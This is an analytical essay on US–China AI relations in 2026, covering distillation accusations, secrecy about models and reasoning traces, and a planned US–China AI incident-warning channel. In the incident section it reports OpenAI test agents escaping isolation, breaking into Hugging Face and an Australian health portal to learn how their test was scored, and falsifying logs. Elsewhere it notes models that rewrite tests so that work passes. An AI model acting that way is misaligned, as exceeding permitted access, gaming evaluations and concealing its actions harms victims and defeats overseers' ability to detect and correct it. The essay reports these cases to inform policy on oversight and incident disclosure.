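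State media are poor evidence of what China's leaders privately fear. Suppose *Global Times* would attack an essay like this 95 per cent of the time if the leaders were truly alarmed, and 90 per cent of the time if they were not. An attack should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance of real alarm only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Even that increase may be too large. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts in *Global Times* who say that American executives want a slowdown in order to contain China, and that American officials reject one for the same reason. If the experts treat both positions as proof of hostile intent, their accusation does not depend much on what Americans propose.

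But state media are good evidence of what Beijing wants people to hear, and the editorials attacked the restrictions on China and the wish to preserve an American lead far more than the idea that AI needs careful handling. *China Daily* even ended its editorial by saying that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. Beijing would have had little reason to print that ten days before a summit if it regarded AI safety as nothing but an American trick.

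Despite the criticism, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

### A quieter response to Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The level means the model could create new routes to severe harm if people misused it or failed to control it. OpenAI was at least as frank about its model's power as Anthropic had been in April.

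Two weeks later, Chen (2026) mentioned the announcement without anger in a *Global Times* report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Chen listed it among recent American disclosures, alongside four cases in which Claude models had got into outside computer systems without permission, and took the list as a sign that advanced AI was starting to act beyond the limits its developers had set. Chen argued that winning the race would not protect anyone from such risks, and criticized only American politicians and Amodei's remarks about China.

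One newspaper report is too little evidence to conclude that Astra worried Beijing less than Mythos did, and officials may have reacted in private. Chen Yixin's essay also cited OpenAI's technology, twelve days after the designation, so it may partly be a response to Astra. The newspaper report does illustrate that a disclosure can be read mainly as news about accidents. The newspaper treated the disclosures as proof that everyone faced the same danger and used that to argue for cooperation, but it was not reassured that American companies had their models under control.

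### The same suspicion in Washington

American analysts read Chinese proposals for restraint in much the same way. In July 2025, China published a global action plan for AI and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, see two motives behind Beijing's interest in international rules. They believe China intends to cheat, because courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it. They also point out that China is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

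Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, offers nearly the same explanation for American calls to slow down. He says a country that is ahead but finding it harder to stay there wants everyone else to slow down. A proposal for restraint therefore looks like an attempt to freeze the lead if it comes from the leader, or to catch up if it comes from the laggard. Neither country can remove this suspicion with better wording, because it comes from the country's position in the race.

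Dodge and Hochberg compare the Chinese plan with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. They also argue that nobody could verify an AI treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change an inspector could see. They say Claude wrote most of the part of the article that contains these two points. Verification is difficult, as the arms-control theory showed. Their claim about Chinese intentions is weaker, because it rests on Beijing's record in trade agreements and a general view of the Communist Party rather than on evidence from inside the Chinese government. A country that was behind in AI and sincerely feared being dominated would also want limits on the leader, so the proposals alone cannot show China's motive.

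Amodei's essay drew opposite objections in China and the United States. Chinese newspapers called it a plan to hold China back, while President Trump described calls for his government to slow AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Leavy (2026) made the same complaint as Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### Capability, exclusion or stated aims

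The Chinese reactions had at least three possible causes: what Anthropic's model could do, China's lack of access to it, and the stated American wish to stay ahead, which the US acted on through chip controls. These overlapped for most of 2026, so their effects are hard to separate, though the order of events helps a little.

Exclusion alone seems to have mattered least. Anthropic had barred Chinese companies seven months before it announced Mythos, and Chinese programmers kept admiring its products and finding ways to use them. The officials in Bloomberg's report complained specifically about being shut out of Mythos. Being refused a tool is much more worrying when others could use it against you. Just Security reports that allied European governments, also largely left out, asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Meanwhile, the Trump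 administration was reportedly resisting Anthropic's plan to admit another 70 organisations to Glasswing.

Access to Mythos would have addressed only part of the Chinese complaint. Chinese engineers could have searched their own systems for flaws, but the United States would still have had the model, and Anthropic could have switched off Chinese accounts in a crisis. Anthropic also had a serious reason to refuse access. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, and a model with Mythos's capabilities would have been far more useful to them.

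Capability best explains the fear of attack. IDC's analysts and the minister of state security both described what such a model could do to Chinese infrastructure, and neither warning would have made much sense before a model had those skills. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the technology writers who learned of it in April were impressed and not especially frightened. This may be because their jobs do not involve defending infrastructure such as power grids.

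Stated aims best explain the public anger in September. Amodei's essay announced no new model and changed nobody's access, but the Foreign Ministry rebuked it within two days. Beijing could also draw on a policy paper from May, in which Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that companies in those countries had already built the "tools for AI dominance". Public anger doesn't necessarily indicate fear, however, because a government may protest loudest about a policy it expects to withstand. Qi's report also boasted that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was about to be permanently outmatched.

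The American government's conduct probably strengthened each of these causes. Dodge and Hochberg describe a June letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls. The wording was so vague that they could not tell whether it covered the models, their use or both, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos and a related model, Fable, from release. By 1 September the company had put a version of this class of model back on general sale, with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. A Chinese official would have taken the letter as a sign that Washington decided who could use the technology, whatever the company intended. The same government's attempt to ban its own agencies from using Anthropic's products was evidence pointing the other way.

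A developer can send some of these messages without the others. Anthropic could have published every test result in the April system card without publishing a paper about American leadership, and Amodei could have argued for slowing down without promising to widen the lead. But the chip controls would have stayed in force whatever either of them wrote. Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society quoted by KPBS, asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts its access to the computing power that advanced AI needs.

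## What secrecy about AI systems leads others to suspect

Developers that publish a great deal about their models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, still withhold some things, including the models' reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in words before answering it, and researchers call these words a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

An outsider could learn things from a model's reasoning trace that the answer alone does not show. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program, and the program then passes its test. The trace might show that the model found the fault, or that it failed to find it and rewrote the test. Traces are imperfect evidence because a model may leave out something that influenced it, but little else shows why a model acted as it did.

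American developers normally hide these traces, according to ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態*, a Japanese trade report. When OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it said it was hiding the traces both to protect a competitive advantage and to monitor them for signs of bad behaviour. If customers could read the traces, the company would be under pressure to train the model to reason politely and within the rules, and the traces might then stop showing bad behaviour. Hiding them can therefore make a model safer, but a foreign reader has to trust the company's account of what they contain.

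### Distillation and the American accusations

Distillation makes reasoning traces valuable to rivals. A developer that copies only another model's answer to a hard mathematics problem may get a single number to train on. If it also copies the trace, it gets every step that led to the number, and its own model can learn to take similar steps on new problems.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had about 150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total. Its prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produced a substitute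 for the hidden reasoning trace. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct the traces too.

The US government soon made the same charge. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts that in April a House committee approved a bill to list and sanction companies that distil American models without permission, and that the White House issued a memo on the subject the next day. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released six days earlier.

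On 8 September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. By the middle of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies believed Z.AI had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to teach its own models to reason.

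Some of the agencies' dates are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September. The agencies may mean later updates to R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out after the period they give.

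Outside experts doubted the charge about Kimi K3 in particular. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some thought Fable had come out too recently to be the main source of K3's abilities. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence, some of whom drew attention to K3's technical innovations. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That suggests Moonshot trained K3 on text from Claude, but Moonshot could have either extracted the text in secret or collected it from the internet, where it is plentiful.

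### How China replied

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said that there was no evidence for the accusations and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The statement's American translators remark that it denies Chinese companies distilled American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also quotes the ministry as saying that the United States wanted a "computing power monopoly".

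Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese reply. It argues that a developer cannot copy a model's efficient design from its answers, and that progress depends increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and improves from the results. The first point is sound, but the second is weaker because Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for this kind of training. Fudan's main example of American copying is Composer 2, a coding model that the company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to build on, whereas the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts to get round a ban.

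Some large-scale copying probably happened. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular laboratories through internet addresses and other records, and that other companies had seen the same activity. But those records are private, and Anthropic uses the episode to argue for the chip controls it already favoured. It is much less certain how far Chinese progress depends on copying. A full account of each model's training data would help settle this, but leading developers in both countries rarely publish one. The agencies dismiss DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It is well documented that American officials suspect theft behind China's undisclosed training data, and that Chinese officials see America's efforts to protect its models as an attempt to keep a monopoly.

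American countermeasures could also make it harder for outsiders to check a model's safety. US security agencies advise companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). A company might limit the depth of reasoning or switch the user to a weaker model. But safety testers, like distillers, send thousands of similar prompts, and a tester in China would probably need a proxy service to reach Claude, so to Anthropic the tester could look much like a distiller. The tester could not know whether a poor result came from the model itself or from a version weakened on purpose.

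### Models that stay inside the company

A company normally has a model for some time before releasing it, and may then offer it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to announce, on leaks and on spying. These sources reveal more about how capable a model is than about how careful its developer is. According to ChinaTalk, for instance, leaked documents described Anthropic's Mythos class as larger than its Opus models. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack that reconstructs the design of a small AI model from the power its hardware uses. A spy who did this to a larger model would still not know whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous behaviour.

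Current laws give foreign governments little information about AI models that companies use only internally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the summaries are confidential, and a company has to publish a report on a specific model only when it makes that model available to others. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. California officials may therefore see reassuring information that Chinese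 officials do not, and neither can expect much information about a Chinese company's internal models.

Unseen models also make it difficult to tell who is ahead and by how much. Suppose American companies release a model with a certain ability seven months before Chinese companies do. If the Americans had held their model back for one month and the Chinese had held theirs back for four, the real American lead was four months. If the Americans had held theirs back for five months and the Chinese had released theirs at once, the lead was twelve months. Since both governments must guess these delays, one could think the race was close while the other thought it was nearly over.

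An official who fears accidents has reason to worry about a model that a company uses only internally. It may be the company's most capable system, and staff may give it access to valuable code and computers before any outsider has tested it. If the model misbehaves, perhaps only the company will notice. An official who fears dominance worries that the company or its government is already using an ability that nobody else can study or prepare for.

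Some people in the United States have voiced the second worry about China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", though he cited no evidence of a particular hidden model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at only six to nine months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the distillation campaigns, saying in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. If Chinese companies depend on copying as heavily as he believes, they are unlikely to be hiding anything much better than American models.

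Founder Park, the Chinese outlet that criticised Anthropic's handling of Mythos, predicted in an April article that AI companies would become more secretive to prevent leaks, and that rivals would find it increasingly hard even to learn how the best models worked. That may well happen, and it would probably make Chinese officials more suspicious, but the article does not show that any official already suspects an American company of hiding a model.

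### Published models with little published testing

Chinese developers are often more open than American ones about the model itself. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. Running a model gives a rival much better evidence of its capability than a table of scores in a system card. Hamit reports that when Kimi K3 first appeared, outsiders could not fully check many of Moonshot's claims because the company had not yet released the weights.

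Outsiders can test a model's safety when its weights are published, but they cannot learn from the weights what the developer tested before release or what result would have made it hold the model back. By the time an outsider finds a dangerous ability, people around the world may already have copied the model. American companies, by contrast, tend to publish long accounts of testing for models that Chinese officials cannot examine.

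The papers that Chinese developers published about their 2025 models contain some safety results. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers and compares it with other open models. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 gives its score on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in *Nature* that September, eight months after R1's release, rates the model's safety as moderate, or better with a separate system that filters risky exchanges. Anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that filter. These tests mostly measure whether a model recognises or refuses harmful requests. They reveal much less about what it could do for someone who got past its refusals, which is what a dangerous-capability evaluation measures.

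Outside assessments in 2025 also found weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades in the D range in its winter AI Safety Index, but it graded the American companies xAI and Meta about as badly. The index relies heavily on published documents, so a company gets little credit for tests it runs in private. In September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models directly. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested alongside it complied with 8 per cent. The result is good evidence of how easily people can misuse the model, but not of how many tests DeepSeek ran.

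American officials have generally treated these weaknesses as a reason not to trust Chinese products. Commenting on the September tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The White House memo of April 2026 warned that companies distilling American models could strip out the models' security protocols, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. Anthropic similarly claims that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This is plausible, since filters that run separately from the model do not pass to the copy, but the company does not compare particular models to support the claim.

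A developer that publishes little about its safety testing may not have tested for dangerous abilities, may have tested and kept the results private, or may have reported them only to the authorities. China requires companies to assess many public chatbots and register them with the internet regulator, but much of that testing concerns forbidden political content. By the earlier calculation about silence, a missing report is strong evidence of carelessness only if careful developers would normally have published one. Chinese developers have fewer legal reasons to publish than their Californian competitors, so an American official should not draw the same conclusion from a missing Chinese report as from a missing Californian one.

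The American officials quoted here talk mainly about theft, unreliable products and weak protection against misuse, although the theory of silence suggests that thin reports should make them fear an accident. Axios reports that officials and lawmakers also fear China could use powerful AI for surveillance, hacking and military decisions, all of which would require an AI that works as its owners intend. These public statements show more fear of dominance than fear that Chinese developers will lose control of their models. Private opinion may be different, because a politician who is trying to win support for sanctions or sell American technology has good reason to emphasise the threat of dominance.

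### The argument for secrecy

Arnold makes a strong case for keeping some AI secret, even though he has written at length about the harms of government secrecy. He compares leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and thinks disclosure rules cannot protect them from Chinese spies. He cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. His plan would leave low-risk models mostly alone. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose their safety tests but keep weights and new methods secret. The government would treat the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

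Secrecy can also keep attackers from learning how to bypass a model's safeguards and, judging by the race models, spare a careful leader from having to cut precautions to stay ahead. But Arnold's plan would hide the evidence of precautions taken with the models that most worry a rival. It might not hide the models themselves, since he thinks Chinese intelligence probably already has access to some American weights and designs. Beijing might then know how powerful a model was without seeing any of its owners' work to control it.

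Computer security experts have long argued against protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works, which they call security by obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the argument to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and designers who depend on secrecy may become overconfident. Publishing the flaw lets others find a fix and avoid the same mistake.

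Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help as one layer of protection, because attackers must first work out what they are facing. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that publishing code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

The advice to alter answers in secret illustrates the weakness they describe. It works best when distillers do not suspect it, but the agencies recommended it in a public document. The same document says Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such defences. The measure may still raise a distiller's costs, but a company would be unwise to rely on it.

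This argument applies much better to safeguards than to reasoning traces or weights. A bank can publish the design of its vault without handing over the money inside, and a developer could likewise explain how it approves a release, who can stop one and which dangers it tests for. But a rival that obtains the developer's traces or weights gains something valuable even if every safeguard works, so Kerckhoffs's principle gives the developer no reason to publish them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a middle course, in which the public learns more about safety practices and pre-release testing while outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers help check the developer's claims.

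Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. AI developers can handle faults in their software the same way. But nobody may know how to reliably remove a dangerous tendency from a model, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot recall the copies. A developer that waits for a fix before telling anyone could wait indefinitely, and a rival that later discovered the problem would have trouble distinguishing caution from a cover-up.

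## Safety incidents: public reports and the US–China warning channel

A company can keep a fault it finds in its own laboratory secret, but when its AI breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may disclose the break-in first. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, for example, a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

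OpenAI published that report on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. Redwood Research and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, published their own accounts the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that they also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

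### What the Hugging Face reports revealed

The accident official from the opening example would probably worry most about how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. Hugging Face had told the public about the attack first, and falsified logs would make the next case harder to spot. She would find some reassurance in OpenAI's response. The company contained the agents and paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An outside group also examined the agents' reasoning.

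Her colleague who defends the country's networks would notice that hundreds of agents had worked together, with nobody directing them, to break into a technology company and cover their tracks. He would wonder what such agents could do under a government's direction. METR's finding about the scoring system would matter less to him, because a state that learned to control the agents could choose their targets.

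Some facts in the reports mattered to only one of the two officials. The date on which OpenAI recognised its agents is evidence about control but reveals almost nothing about their skill. The numbers of agents and messages are evidence of both. Hugging Face's engineers could have repaired their systems without those numbers, since they mainly needed to know where the agents had been and how to keep them out. But outsiders could hardly have judged how badly the isolation had failed without a rough idea of them. A private warning to a victim can therefore leave out much that a public report needs.

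No foreign government seems to have responded publicly to the Hugging Face attack itself, perhaps because the attacker and the victim were both American. In China, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on the business site Huxiu, treated the attack as an example of AI getting out of control in a world without AI rules comparable to those for finance or aviation. OpenAI would have hoped for that reading, but it comes from only one columnist.

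A second case involved a foreign government. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents also got into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The breach concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government reportedly did not learn of it for months.

After a delay that long, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company missed the intrusion or noticed it and kept quiet. The accident official would worry either way, about poor monitoring or about concealment. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If Chinese engineers had been the first to find the agents in a Chinese health database, the intrusion followed by months of American silence would have looked much like espionage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits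 Times, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

### The channel announced in September

The United States and China announced at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a line through which governments warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own on 26 September.

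ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts. The American text creates a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", due to meet again "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text creates a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", due to meet again "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The term does not appear in *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

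President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could take the phrase literally. Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger problem. According to Huxiu, the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side can set the threshold alone. China wants the rules to be reciprocal.

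The dialogue grew out of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's Ministry of Commerce, the two countries held their first AI dialogue during the September round of those talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. This arrangement gives the two governments regular contact, but trade negotiators are not the best people to recognise a runaway agent, and a tariff dispute could disrupt the talks. So far the talks have continued despite such disputes. China took part less than two weeks after American agencies accused six of its companies of distillation, and the US trade representative kept chip controls off the agenda.

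On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Beijing had given up its broader plans for governing AI in favour of Washington's narrower interest in safety and warnings. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

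### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

Huxiu's columnist suspects that a near miss at sea prompted the agreement. He cites a CNN report of 18 September, based on four sources, that an intelligence analyst at US special operations command used an AI chatbot in the spring to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report, found it baseless and had the operation called off.

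The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not familiar with the matter. The columnist links the matter to the AI talks because the talks began two days after CNN's report. Neither government has made that link, and *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) notes that the two governments had agreed to new talks on AI safety in May.

If the account is right, this was more dangerous than either of OpenAI's intrusions, because a chatbot's mistake nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese ship. The United States would also have been very unlikely to report it, since a warning would have revealed how its special forces use AI and what they suspected the ship of carrying. Because the operation stopped in time, Beijing had no damage to ask about.

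### What November added

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, which the Treasury released on 11 November. Each side would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to a summary of the official text by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He gave no starting date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

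The phrase "its own models" may cause trouble. A company in Texas could run a Chinese model whose weights are public, give it access to the internet and lose control of it. China might not know about the incident, and the United States could say that the model was Chinese.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree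 on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

The formal dialogue was a separate event, which the two governments had set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. There seems to be no public account of whether it took place or what it produced. The warning channel is also still largely a promise. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not name the people who would staff the channel or describe what would follow an alert. Neither government has published a list of what would trigger an alert or any rules on confidentiality.

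### Which accidents deserve a call

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government calls the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach of a Chinese health portal like the one in Australia would be the kind of incident Triolo describes, but it probably wouldn't be serious enough to fit Chan's description if the agents only looked at data.

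A low threshold could produce too many calls. Huxiu cites a British organisation, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI getting out of control in July, or about ten a day. Most were presumably minor, but officials who received ten warnings a day might miss a serious one. With a high threshold, each call would be alarming, and the two sides would have little practice in making them.

Governments faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature that September, forty years before China announced the AI channel. It requires a state to notify others at once if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's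 safety. The state must then supply specific information, most of which has a counterpart in AI.

| Required by the 1986 convention | Counterpart in an AI warning | What a rival might learn about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agents acted and which networks they entered | Little, if the rival has already found them |
| The facility or activity involved | The company and the kind of work the agents were doing | Perhaps that an unannounced model exists |
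| The known or assumed cause, where relevant to the release crossing a border | That a test reached the open internet and nobody ordered an attack | Little, unless it includes how the agents got out |
| The general character and amount of the release | What the agents copied, changed or left behind | Some evidence of their skill |
| Protective measures outside the site | Accounts to close and software to repair | Possibly a flaw that nobody else knew about |
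| How the release will probably behave over time | Whether the agents are still running and could spread | Some evidence of how well they work unsupervised |

The convention does not require states to share a reactor's blueprints or report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may report such accidents voluntarily. States can also supply details in confidence, which limits how the recipient may use them. Each member must name a contact point that is available at all hours. An AI agreement could copy all of these rules, but an exemption for military systems would exclude the cargo ship.

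The convention fits AI less well in one respect, because a government cannot describe what its AI agents did without revealing something about what they can do, whereas a radioactive cloud reveals very little about how advanced the reactor was.

This matters least when the damage has already reached the rival, who can study it directly. From a warning, the rival then mainly learns who owned the agents and whether anyone sent them, which is what it most needs to know. But if an accident never leaves the developer's computers, a warning may be the rival's first evidence that such a system exists. A duty to report only effects across borders, like the one in the convention, would therefore reveal much less than a duty to report every serious failure, but it would also leave out many of the failures the accident official would most like to hear about.

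### Whether the other side would believe it

A government that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Suppose a Chinese official finds an American company's agents in a port's network and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that someone sent them deliberately. He expects the United States to report an accident after 80 per cent of real accidents and to falsely report one after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. A message calling the intrusion an accident, with no supporting evidence, would lower his estimate of the chance that it was deliberate to 20 per cent.

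Now suppose the message also includes instructions for finding and removing every agent. An attacker would rarely give these away, say 5 per cent of the time, so the official's estimate falls to 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a cunning attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect another. But the instructions limit the damage and make the message more believable, without having to reveal how engineers built or trained the model. If they disclose a flaw that American intelligence had hoped to exploit, the United States also loses a weapon, which should slightly ease the fear of dominance.

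A late warning would persuade the official much less. Once China had found the agents and complained, a deliberate attacker would have more reason to claim an accident. If the official thought a deliberate attacker would do so 60 per cent of the time, a bare message would lower his estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 40 to 33 per cent.

How quickly a warning can be sent depends first on the developer. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its own agents, so no hotline could have carried a warning before then. The developer must also tell its government. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of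 death or serious injury. The usual report goes to a state office that has no part in diplomacy with China.

Governments can also choose what to report. In August 1986 Soviet experts gave foreign colleagues in Vienna a long and surprisingly frank account of Chernobyl, but it put most of the blame on the plant's operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. International experts largely accepted this version and revised it only in 1992. The convention did not end such evasions. In the autumn of 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Most outside evidence pointed to a plant in the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there. Physicists could at least trace the cloud, but an AI agent that works through computers in several countries and falsifies logs is harder to trace.

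Beijing also has reason to be careful about what it shares through such a channel. Former American officials told Chow that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They presumably meant to persuade sceptics at home, but Chinese officials can read the article too. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

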